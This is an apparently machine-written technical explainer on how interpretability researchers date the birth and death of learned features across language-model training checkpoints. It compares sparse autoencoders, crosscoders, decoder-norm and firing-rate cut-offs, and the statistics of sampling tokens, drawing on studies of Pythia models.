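# How to define when a learned feature appears and disappears during a neural network's training

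## What is a learned feature, and why does its date depend on a definition?

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, these adjustments gradually produce internal features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a noun being plural or a passage repeating an earlier one. Developers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers compare checkpoints to find out when a feature appeared and whether the network later lost it.

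A training log records the loss, a measure of prediction error, at each step, but it doesn't record when a feature, such as one for plural nouns, appears. To date a feature, a researcher chooses something to measure at every checkpoint and a level that counts as enough. If the researcher reports that the feature appeared at step 4,000, that is the first checkpoint where the measurement reached the chosen level, and it is the feature's birth date. The death date is the first checkpoint after which the feature no longer passes the same test. A different measurement or level can give different dates for the same network.

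### Features as directions

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has a list of numbers called its activations. In Pythia-160M, a small open model that much of this research uses, the list has 768 entries, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activations as a sum, $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present on the token. The model may need a complicated computation to determine whether a noun is plural, and only the last step, from strengths to activations, has to be linear.

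Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as superposition. A space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm while features are rare, because two overlapping features then seldom occur on the same token. But it complicates dating a feature, because overlapping features add slightly to the strength measured along its direction. That strength is hardly ever exactly zero, even at a checkpoint that lacks the feature, so the date depends on the threshold chosen for counting the feature as present.

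Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that a person can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the neuron definition in mind and warned against settling on a definition too early. None of the three is enough to date a feature. If any function of the input counts, a network with random weights already has countless features. If a person has to understand the property, the date depends partly on the person. The neuron definition depends on what some larger network would do, so it gives a researcher nothing to measure at, say, step 4,000 of training this one.

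The vocabulary has not settled since. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use "feature" for linear directions, elements of a fitted dictionary and components of a circuit, among other things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the related term "concept" as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not humans have a name for it. This is close to what researchers hope to date, but the definition includes no method for detecting a concept at a checkpoint. In practice, they have mostly dated elements of a fitted dictionary.

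### One dictionary per checkpoint

The basic tool is the sparse autoencoder, a dictionary fitted to the activations of one checkpoint. It rebuilds each activation vector $a$ from a few entries:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry $i$ is a latent. It has a decoder vector $d_i$, which is a direction in activation space, and a code $z_i$, which measures how strongly the latent is active on the token. The function $\sigma$ sets most codes to zero. Fitting adjusts the weights until the rebuilt vector $\hat a$ is close to $a$ with few nonzero codes, in the hope that each latent then stands for one feature.

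One way to follow features through training is to fit such a dictionary at every checkpoint and look for each latent again at the next. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) do this at seven checkpoints in *Features have life history. And we should care*. Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so latent 512 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 512 in the next. The researchers therefore match latents afterwards by how closely their activations correlate over 20,000 token positions. If the matching misses a pair, the same feature is recorded as a death at one checkpoint and a birth at the next.

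A latent in one dictionary may have no match in another even when the network has not changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) fitted dictionaries of 131,000 latents to the same activations of the language model Llama 3 8B, varying only the random seed, and found that the dictionaries shared only 30% of their latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more overlap among 96 dictionaries fitted to one layer of GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, counting it as reappearing if the other dictionary held a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so the figures need not conflict.

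Even the milder figure is a problem for dating, because with that matching rule about a quarter of latents would seem to disappear between two fits of a single checkpoint. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that hardly ever recur also fire less often and add little to the reconstruction, so dates for prominent latents should be more reliable than the average suggests.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

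A crosscoder avoids the matching step by fitting several sets of activations at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) proposed it for comparing the layers of one model or comparing different models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Two later papers applied it to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen where a model's activations or its accuracy on grammar tests had shifted.

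The procedure starts by running the same text $x$ through every checkpoint $t$ and collecting the activations $a^t(x)$. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix, and the crosscoder adds up their outputs to get a single code per latent. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder vectors $d_i^t$, which turn the shared codes back into that checkpoint's activations:

$$z(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W^t_{\text{enc}}\,a^t(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^t(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i^t + b^t_{\text{dec}}$$

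Fitting minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the codes sparse. In its simplest form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_t \big\|a^t(x) - \hat a^t(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i z_i(x)\,\big\|d_i^t\big\|$$

where $\|d_i^t\|$ is the decoder norm, the length of latent $i$'s decoder vector at checkpoint $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

The penalty multiplies each code by its decoder norm. If it counted codes alone, fitting could halve every code and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Including the norm prevents this. It also penalizes a decoder vector's length at every checkpoint, so the vector shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where its latent does not help to rebuild the activations. This is why Ge and colleagues treat the decoder norm as a sign of whether a feature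 is present.

Lindsey and colleagues compute the norm of a latent's decoder vector separately for each layer or model, then add the norms. Treating the decoder vectors as one long vector and taking a single norm gives a better tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. However, they suggest this only when nobody needs to find latents specific to one layer or model, and dating a feature requires finding those latents.

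Because the code is shared, latent 7 at step 1,000 and latent 7 at step 100,000 are the same latent by construction. This choice identifies a latent by the tokens it responds to and allows its direction to change. Ge and colleagues found that most latents' directions change so much around step 1,000 that the vectors before and after are nearly perpendicular. If features were identified by direction alone, a feature present both before and after that step would count as two.

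The shared code also has a drawback, which is that it doesn't show when in training a latent responds to a token. It pools activations from every checkpoint, so a non-zero code shows only that the latent responds to the token at some point in training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that a test on the code alone would make a latent active on a token at all checkpoints or at none. Like Ge and colleagues, they multiply the code by the decoder norm at each checkpoint and compare the result with a threshold, so a latent can be active at one checkpoint and inactive at another.

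In experiments by Ge and colleagues, crosscoders, which share one set of features across checkpoints, were about as accurate at each checkpoint as sparse autoencoders fitted to that checkpoint alone. But the memory and computation they need grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which is one reason studies use dozens at most.

Crosscoders also differ in how they keep codes sparse. The L1 penalty in the loss above grows in proportion to each code's size, so it shrinks useful contributions along with useless ones. JumpReLU sets a code to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which is learned separately for each latent. BatchTopK ranks the codes in a batch of inputs, weighted by decoder norm, then keeps a fixed number of the largest and sets the rest to zero. Bayazit and colleagues use L1 and Ge and colleagues use a form of JumpReLU, so their decoder norms are not directly comparable.

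### The latent is not the feature

A feature belongs to the network and a latent belongs to the dictionary, so either can exist without the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared a base model with its chat version and found latents whose decoder vector had vanished for the base model even though the base model's activations contained the concept. The same could happen between checkpoints, so a decoder norm of zero at step 500 may mean that the network has not yet learned the feature, or only that this latent does not represent it at that step.

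Latents can also appear when the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and others, who fitted dictionaries to networks with random weights and still found latents with plausible explanations. An interpretable latent at step 0 is therefore not evidence of learning. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. For example, Ge and colleagues describe a latent, number 18341, that responds to plural nouns. Its date is a fact about their crosscoder, and it would take further evidence to show that Pythia-160M began to represent plural nouns on that date.

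### The parts of a dating rule

A complete rule has four parts: a quantity to measure, a cut-off, a persistence requirement (how many checkpoints in a row must pass) and a grid of checkpoints at which to measure. Published work often leaves one of them implicit. An unusually full example comes from He and colleagues, who study the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into scores for the next token. They ask when its rows come to reflect word categories such as nouns for animals. They measure the accuracy of a simple classifier that reads those rows. The cut-off is an accuracy of 0.55 or 0.05 above the accuracy at the start of training, whichever is higher. A category counts as decodable when its accuracy stays at or above the cut-off for three successive checkpoints, on a grid of 32. By this rule, all 35 categories in Pythia-160M become decodable by step 1,000.

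An invented example shows how much each part of the definition can matter. Suppose a latent's decoder norm is 0.05 at step 512, 0.35 at step 1,000, 0.25 at step 2,000, 0.45 at step 4,000, 0.8 at step 8,000 and 1.0 at step 16,000. With a cut-off of 0.3 and no persistence requirement, the birth date is step 1,000. If the norm must stay above 0.3 for three checkpoints in a row, the date is step 4,000. If the cut-off is 0.5 and there is no persistence requirement, it is step 8,000. The original rule also gives step 4,000 if the checkpoint grid leaves out step 1,000.

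Actual rules vary at least as widely. The table includes one from *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses a crosscoder to compare a student model before and after it trains with a teacher model.

| Study | Quantity | Cut-off | Persistence | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues (lifetime of a latent) | Decoder norm | Above 0.3 | None; every checkpoint above the cut-off counts | 32 |
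| Stecher and colleagues (birth) | Firing rate, and correlation with earlier latents | Active on at least 0.5% of tokens, with no accepted match (0.5 or more) at the previous checkpoint | None | 7 |
| *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (gain or loss) | Number of firings | At least 10 at one checkpoint and none at the other | None | 2 |
| He and colleagues (word category) | Classifier accuracy | 0.55, or 0.05 above the starting accuracy if higher | Three in a row | 32 |

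For latents, there are four main quantities to choose from. The decoder norm is the length of the latent's decoder vector at a checkpoint. The firing rate is the share of tokens on which the latent is active at that checkpoint. The reconstruction contribution is how much of the checkpoint's activations the latent accounts for, and researchers can estimate it by measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes without the latent. The indirect effect is how much a chosen output measure changes when researchers remove the latent's contribution. One such measure is the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is" after a plural subject.

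These rules can disagree about the same latent. For example, a latent that responds only to the name of an obscure chemical may have a long decoder vector from early in training, so a norm rule gives it an early birth date. It fires on perhaps one token in a million, so a rule that requires it to fire on 0.5% of tokens never gives it one. Removing the latent barely changes the average reconstruction and has no effect on a test of verb agreement, though it might matter a good deal for a question about that chemical.

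## What does a decoder-norm threshold date?

All checkpoints share one code per token, so a latent's contribution to their activations differs only because its decoder vectors differ. If a latent's decoder norm is 0.2 at step 1,000 and 0.8 at step 10,000, its contribution on any token where it is active is four times as large at the later step. A decoder-norm rule therefore dates the growth of the latent's contribution. Whether that date also marks when the network acquired a feature depends on how fitting sets the norm and on what the researcher compares the norm with.

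### Why the norm shrinks where a latent is not useful

The sparsity penalty and the reconstruction error both shorten a decoder vector at checkpoints where its latent is not useful. If the network at step 100 does not yet represent plurality, a long decoder vector for a plural-noun latent would add something to the reconstruction that the activations do not contain, and so increase the error.

For the L1 penalty, a short calculation shows how much the penalty itself shortens the vector. Take one latent and hold its codes and all other latents fixed. Let $r^t$ be the part of the activations at checkpoint $t$ that the other latents leave unexplained. Without a penalty, the best decoder vector would be $m^t = \mathbb{E}[z\,r^t]/\mathbb{E}[z^2]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. With the penalty, the best vector has the same direction but is shorter:

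$$\|d^t\| = \max\left(0,\ \|m^t\| - \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]}\right)$$

The amount subtracted is the same at every checkpoint because the code is shared. If the code is always 0 or 1, that amount is $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, vectors that would have had lengths of 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 shrink to 0, 0.4 and 0.9. The shortest vanishes even though it would have helped the reconstruction slightly, which is one way to get the false zeros that Minder and colleagues describe.

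In practice, many decoder norms never reach zero. With the JumpReLU gate that Ge and colleagues use, a latent contributes to a token only if its code times its decoder norm exceeds a threshold. Once the norm is so small that no token passes, shrinking it further reduces neither the error nor the penalty. For example, if the threshold is 0.1, its initial value in their training, and the latent's largest code is 5, no token passes once the norm falls to 0.02. Latents that are inactive at a checkpoint therefore keep small positive norms there, which Ge and colleagues accept because the design makes their crosscoders perform significantly better. Because of these leftover norms, a test for presence needs a cut-off above zero, and He and colleagues, who use the same gate, check norms against firing rates and reconstruction.

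Exact zeros are also rare without this gate. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the language models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B using BatchTopK, and almost never saw a norm of zero. Even for the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama, the Qwen norm was on average about an eighth of the Llama norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken attribute this to the joint loss, which favours latents that help to reconstruct both models. If the same bias operates between checkpoints, it could give a latent some norm before the network has the feature, and so make its birth date too early.

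One crosscoder design for finding features that belong to one model reserves some latents for each model and fixes those latents' decoder vectors for the other model at zero. In simulated data with known concepts, it found more of the concepts specific to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives. The design would be hard to extend to a long series of checkpoints, because each possible unbroken lifespan would need its own group of latents, and 32 checkpoints allow 528 such lifespans.

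### When latents form in Pythia

Ge and colleagues studied layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, both middle layers. They fitted their crosscoders on 800 million tokens, with 6,144 to 98,304 latents for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one. They used 32 checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000, including 20 before step 10,000.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. The first group, initialization latents, already have a substantial norm at step 0. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover and then gradually decline. These latents tend to respond to specific tokens, which even a network with random weights can tell apart because each token enters it as a different vector. A norm rule dates their birth to step 0. The activations do contain these features at that point, but the date doesn't mark anything the network learned. If the threshold lies within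 the dip, a rule without a persistence requirement will also record a death and a return around step 128.

Emergent latents begin to grow later, mostly around step 1,000, and peak at many different steps. Some grow abruptly and others slowly, and a few appear only late in training. A latent that first passes the cut-off at the step 1,000 checkpoint could have passed it at any point after the previous checkpoint, at step 512.

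Ge and colleagues found the same timing in two more Pythia-160M models trained from different random seeds, and again when they fitted a crosscoder on educational web pages. In a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford, emergent latents also began to rise around step 1,000, but initialization latents peaked some way into training instead of at the start. The researchers attribute this difference to their rescaling of each checkpoint's activations to the same average length, which is $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7, for a model with 768 dimensions. Early in GPT-2's training, the vectors that mark each token's position are so large that they account for most of this length, which leaves little for the latents that respond to particular tokens.

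After such rescaling, a decoder norm measures a latent's strength relative to the rest of the activations, so it can rise because the others have shrunk. Without rescaling, it can rise because activations are larger overall. Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in a chat model than in its base model, which raised the chat model's decoder norms even for latents the two models shared.

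Ge and colleagues also found evidence of a change around step 1,000 without using a crosscoder. Early in training, while the loss was falling quickly and most emergent latents had yet to form, the model's predictions came to match how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur in text. The loss approached the lowest value a model could reach from those frequencies alone. The researchers therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a later feature-learning phase. This evidence supports the general timing, but it can't confirm when any single latent appeared.

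A further measure does use the decoder vectors. It estimates how much of the activation space each latent has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat d_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1. A latent perpendicular to all others has a value of 1, and two latents that have identical vectors and are perpendicular to the rest have 0.5 each. The total over all latents fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder. Ge and colleagues suggest that the network compresses its initialization features to make room for emergent ones. The measure comes from the same decoder vectors as the birth dates, so it is not an independent check on those dates.

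### Birth, peak and lifetime

The norms also suggest an order in which different types of feature develop. Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out three types of latent in the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder. They found 230 previous-token latents, whose activation depends on the token just before the current one. Another 827 were induction latents, which are active on the second A in a pattern such as A B … A B and help predict that B will follow. The other 822 were context-sensitive latents, which are active throughout certain kinds of passage, such as text about computers.

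Previous-token latents arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction and context-sensitive latents mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order agrees with earlier research, which found that the attention heads responsible for induction rely on other heads that pass on information about the previous token. The order is not built into the classification, because the rules for classifying a latent use only the text on which it is active, not its norms. The order should also be less sensitive to the exact cut-off than a single latent's birth date, since it is based on hundreds of latents whose dates are mostly far apart.

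The researchers then tested whether more complex features develop later. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent latents from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings correlated modestly with the step at which a latent's norm peaked ($r = 0.309$, $p = 0.002$). Peak time accounts for just under 10% of the variation in the ratings.

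The correlation also concerns peaks, which can come long after births. Two latents could both pass the cut-off at step 1,000, with one peaking at step 5,000 and the other at step 143,000. Ge and colleagues found that the time from emergence to peak varied considerably, so the correlation does not establish that complex latents are born later. He and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the readout, whose latents changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, although at most 2% of them peaked in that window. Peak time needs no cut-off, but if a norm levels off near its maximum, small fluctuations determine which checkpoint counts as the peak.

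Ge and colleagues define a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. In the 98,304-latent crosscoder for Pythia-160M, most emergent latents had lifetimes above 60% of the checkpoints, or at least 20 of the 32. Only 21 of the checkpoints are at step 1,000 or later, so a latent that forms at step 1,000 and never fades has a lifetime of 66%. The typical lifetime is therefore close to the maximum possible for most emergent latents, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the network retains most of what it learns.

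A latent's lifetime can look very different when counted in checkpoints rather than in training steps. A latent that is above the cut-off only from step 1,000 to step 9,000 is above it at nine checkpoints, which span about 6% of training, while one that is above it from step 47,000 to the end has only eight checkpoints but spans 67% of training. A short lifetime also may not mean that the network lost the feature, since a different latent may have taken over the same concept.

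Ge and colleagues use the norm itself in their lifetime formula. They rescale each latent's norms to a maximum of 1 when they plot individual latents, but don't mention rescaling in the definition of lifetime. Taken as written, the definition makes 0.3 an absolute cut-off, the same for every latent regardless of how large its norm becomes.

### The scale of a norm is arbitrary

The trouble with an absolute cut-off is that nothing in the fit determines how large a latent's norms should be. Multiply all of a latent's codes by a positive constant $c$ and divide its decoder vectors by $c$ at every checkpoint. Its contribution to each token stays the same:

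$$(c\,z_i)\left(\frac{d_i^t}{c}\right) = z_i\,d_i^t$$

The reconstruction is therefore unchanged. He et al. point out that their gate and penalty do not change either, because both depend only on the code multiplied by the decoder norm. The L1 penalty is also unchanged. The two versions of the latent are equally good by every measure used in fitting, but an absolute cut-off can give them different dates. If a latent has norms of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 at three checkpoints, it first exceeds 0.3 at the third. Halving its codes doubles the norms to 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, which moves the birth date to the second checkpoint.

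Because all checkpoints share the same code, the constant must be the same at each one, so the ratios between a latent's norms do not change. In the example, the norm grows fivefold in both versions. He and colleagues conclude that the shape of a norm curve is meaningful, but not its height.

In practice, the scale depends on the starting values and on how fitting proceeds. Ge and colleagues search for the norms that give the lowest initial loss, then start the decoders at all checkpoints from identical values. This may keep latents on roughly similar scales, but the loss does not enforce it. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* sets the starting norm to 0.08 for a crosscoder that compares two models, and reports that fitting crosscoders across layers was quite sensitive to this choice. A norm of 0.3 may therefore represent different strengths for two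 latents in one crosscoder, and researchers have even less reason to reuse the number in another crosscoder. The space estimate $D_i$ has the same weakness because it compares the norms of different latents.

A researcher can remove the ambiguity by multiplying the norm by the latent's average code on the tokens where it is active. If the norm is 0.3 and the average code is 4, the latent's typical contribution has a length of 1.2, or about 4% of an average activation length of 27.7. Rescaling the latent doesn't change this product, so an absolute cut-off on it has a clear meaning.

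### Cut-offs relative to a latent's own maximum

Another solution is to divide each latent's norms by their maximum. Lindsey and colleagues did this to make the curves of different latents easier to compare, and He and colleagues did it before classifying the latents. A cut-off of 0.3 then marks the checkpoint at which a latent's norm exceeds 30% of its maximum.

The change can reverse the order in which two latents seem to appear. In this invented example, latent A has a maximum norm of 2.0 and latent B has one of 0.5. The figures in brackets are shares of each latent's maximum.

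| Step | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.1 (0.05) | 0.05 (0.1) |
| 1,000 | 0.4 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.4) |
| 2,000 | 0.8 (0.4) | 0.25 (0.5) |
| 4,000 | 1.2 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.8) |
| 8,000 | 1.8 (0.9) | 0.5 (1.0) |
| 16,000 | 2.0 (1.0) | 0.5 (1.0) |

With an absolute cut-off of 0.3, A appears at step 1,000 and B at step 4,000. With a cut-off of 0.3 of each latent's own maximum, B appears at step 1,000 and A at step 2,000. The relative cut-off is safer for judging which latent developed earlier, because its dates do not depend on the arbitrary scales of A and B.

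Every latent with a nonzero norm passes a relative cut-off at some checkpoint, however weak it is, because its norm is scaled to a maximum of 1. A latent that never rises above leftover noise can then look fully developed. He and colleagues guard against this by excluding latents whose norm never exceeds 0.01, which reintroduces an absolute cut-off.

The date also depends on later training. If training continued and A's norm reached 5.0, the cut-off would rise from 0.6 to 1.5, and A's birth date would move from step 2,000 to step 8,000 even if its earlier norms stayed the same. A relative rule therefore dates a latent's progress towards the strength it eventually reaches in the part of training that the crosscoder covers.

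### Cut-offs relative to another checkpoint

When a crosscoder covers only two models or checkpoints, researchers often compare the two norms directly. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide one norm by the sum of both. For an earlier checkpoint $a$ and a later checkpoint $b$, this gives

$$R^b = \frac{\|d^b\|}{\|d^a\| + \|d^b\|}$$

Minder and colleagues instead divide the difference between the norms by the larger of them, then shift the result so that it runs from 0 to 1:

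$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^b\| - \|d^a\|}{\max(\|d^a\|,\ \|d^b\|)}\right)$$

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies the same formula to an ordinary language model and one that sends each token through only some of its parts.

Both formulas give 0.5 when the norms are equal, 1 when only the later norm is above zero and 0 when only the earlier one is. Rescaling the latent changes neither value. Between these points, the formulas give different results. With norms of 0.2 and 0.8, $R^b$ is $0.8/(0.2+0.8) = 0.8$, while $\Delta$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.6/0.8) = 0.875$. A cut-off of 0.85 would count this latent as new at the later checkpoint under $\Delta$ but not under $R^b$.

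Minder and colleagues call a latent specific to the chat model if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and specific to the base model if it is at most 0.1. A latent with a $\Delta$ of 0.875 gets none of these labels. A $\Delta$ of 0.9 means the smaller norm is 20% of the larger, whereas an $R^b$ of 0.9 means it is about 11%. A cut-off of 0.9 is therefore stricter with $R^b$, and readers cannot tell which standard a study applied if it reports only a "relative norm".

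The exact cut-off matters less if latents fall into well-separated groups. Lindsey and colleagues found three such groups when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Of a million latents, 4,000 to 5,000 were specific to each model, and the rest were shared. The open-source replication found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 2B, where about 225 of 16,384 latents were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model. But Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty helps create this clean separation.

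A long series of checkpoints is less likely to produce clear gaps. Layers also form a series, and when Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to all 18 layers of a model, most latents peaked at one layer and many faded gradually on either side. In a related experiment, they used a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for stable latents and called the range arbitrary. Likewise, no particular norm separates absence from presence for the slowly growing latents in Pythia.

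With more than two checkpoints, the researcher also has to choose which ones to compare. Comparing neighbours is suited to finding abrupt changes but can miss gradual ones. Suppose a latent's norm doubles at each checkpoint, from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Every pair of neighbours gives an $R^b$ of 0.67 and a $\Delta$ of 0.75, so with a cut-off of 0.9 the latent never counts as new, even though its norm grows eightfold. Comparing the first checkpoint with the last gives an $R^b$ of 0.89 and a $\Delta$ of 0.94, so the latent counts as new under $\Delta$ but not under $R^b$.

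*fmxcoders* (2026) extends relative norms to any number of layers with a measure called norm coherence. This measure ranges from 1, when all of a latent's norm is in one layer, to the number of layers, when the norms are equal. Applied to checkpoints instead of layers, it would show how widely a latent's norm is spread over training, but not when the latent appeared.

### Classifying the whole curve

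He and colleagues classify the shape of each latent's norm curve rather than assign the latent a single date. Their crosscoder reconstructs the rows of the readout instead of activations, but otherwise works the same way. They divide each curve by its maximum and measure training time on a logarithmic scale, so the interval from step 10 to step 100 counts about as much as the one from step 1,000 to step 10,000.

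For Pythia, the early period covers checkpoints from step 0 to step 32, the middle period from step 64 to step 2,000, and the late period from step 3,000 onwards. The researchers check the following rules in order and apply the first that fits. All values are shares of the latent's maximum norm.

| Profile | Rule |
|---|---|
| Persistent | At least 0.5 at 70% or more of checkpoints, with a total range of at most 0.35; or an early maximum, a middle average and a late maximum that are all at least 0.45 |
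| Transitional | Peak in the middle period; middle maximum at least 0.75, and at least 0.35 above both the early and late maxima; late maximum at most 0.30; first and last checkpoints at 0.5 or more no further apart than 35% of logarithmic time |
| Early-decaying | Early maximum at least 0.50, and at least 0.30 above the late maximum; peak by about step 208 |
| Late-emerging | Late maximum at least 0.50, and at least 0.30 above the early maximum; peak after about step 683 |
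| Mixed | None of the above |

The paper's formula for the middle average contains a maximum, apparently a misprint.

The profile names can be misleading. The late period starts only 2% of the way through training, so a latent that reaches full strength at step 3,000 and stays there counts as late-emerging. Most of the emergent latents that Ge and colleagues describe as forming around step 1,000 would also count as late-emerging. A latent that starts at its maximum and gradually loses half its norm can still count as persistent, because the researchers apply the rule for persistence before the one for early decay.

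In the main Pythia-160M dictionary, about 43% of latents were early-decaying, 7% persistent and 50% late-emerging. In Pythia-1B the shares were 24%, 64% and 11%, while in Pythia-6.9B 98% of latents were persistent. Transitional latents, which rise and fall within the middle period, were rare in all three. The shares also change with the dictionary's width and sparsity, so He and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the models alone. The figures therefore don't establish that larger models keep more of their early readout features.

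## How often must a feature fire to count as present?

The decoder norm measures how strongly a latent contributes when it is active, and the firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. To date features by firing rate, a researcher must decide what counts as active, which text to use, how many tokens to examine and how high the rate must be for the feature to count as present.

The definition of "active" depends partly on the dictionary. In some dictionaries, a latent is active whenever its code is above zero. A TopK sparse autoencoder keeps only the $K$ largest codes on each token, so whether a latent is active depends on how its code compares with the others. This also fixes the average firing rate, so training can change which latents fire and on which tokens, but not the average. With $K = 32$ and 32,768 latents, the average latent fires on about 0.1% of tokens at every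 checkpoint, even one with random weights.

How often a latent fires also depends on the text. A latent for chemical names fires more often on chemistry papers than on news stories, so the choice of corpus can change its birth date. If the researcher samples only the first 64 tokens of each document, a latent that responds to repetition over long distances will hardly fire.

The minimum rate rules out rare features. For example, a feature for an obscure chemical's name would fail the 0.5% rule of Stecher and colleagues. Latents near the cut-off can also pass or fail by chance. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, a latent with a true rate of 0.45% fires 90 times on average, but it reaches the required 100 in about one sample in six.

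Their results therefore describe fairly common latents. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, they find that latents appear, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. They also identify about 50 long-lived latents around which many others organise. In four of five cases, firing patterns at the start of training predict which latents will join this group, before the latents' directions have settled. Firing can thus be informative before a rule based on direction would recognise the latent.

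### How many tokens are enough?

If a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance of seeing no firings among $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The table shows the probability that a latent never fires in a sample. For a latent that fires once per million tokens, that probability is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, in a sample of 3 million tokens.

| Tokens examined | Fires once per 100,000 | Once per million | Once per 10 million |
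|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 million | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 3 million | Under 0.01% | 5% | 74% |
| 10 million | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 37% |

Measuring a feature's firing rate takes more tokens than detecting a single firing. For a rate $p$ measured over $N$ tokens, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$, so measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million tokens.

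Real text requires even more tokens, because firings come in clusters. Suppose a chemical's name occurs five times in every document that mentions it. Three million tokens then contain an average of 0.6 such documents, and the chance of seeing none is 55% instead of 5%.

The chance of a false absence also grows with the number of checkpoints. If a researcher draws 3 million fresh tokens at each of 32 checkpoints, a latent that fires at a constant rate of one in a million has about an 80% chance of being absent from at least one sample, even with independent tokens. A gap in the middle of the series would look as if the feature had disappeared and returned. Using the same text at every checkpoint prevents these false gaps, although a feature that never occurs in the text still can't be dated. For a rare feature, a researcher can use fewer tokens by collecting passages where the feature should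 occur, such as a thousand sentences that name the chemical. This tests whether the latent responds to the chemical, but doesn't measure how often the latent fires in ordinary text.

He et al. have no sampling error because they can examine all of the roughly 50,000 rows in Pythia's readout at each of 32 checkpoints. They call a latent dead if it is active on at most one in a million of these 1.6 million combinations of row and checkpoint, which in practice means at most one. None of the latents in their main dictionaries is dead by this test.

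### Why a crosscoder's firing rate depends on its norm

Without a gate, a crosscoder's shared code would give a latent the same firing rate at every checkpoint. With the gate that Ge and colleagues and He and colleagues use, a latent is active only where its code times its decoder norm exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$, so each checkpoint $t$ has its own rate $r_i^t$ for latent $i$:

$$r_i^t = P\big(z_i\,\|d_i^t\| > \theta_i\big) = P\left(z_i > \frac{\theta_i}{\|d_i^t\|}\right)$$

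Here $P$ is the share of tokens that meet the condition. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and a latent's code exceeds 4 on 0.1% of tokens, exceeds 1 on 0.5%, and exceeds 0.1 on 1%. If the latent's decoder norm grows from 0.025 to 0.1 and then to 1, its firing rate grows from 0.1% to 0.5% and then to 1%.

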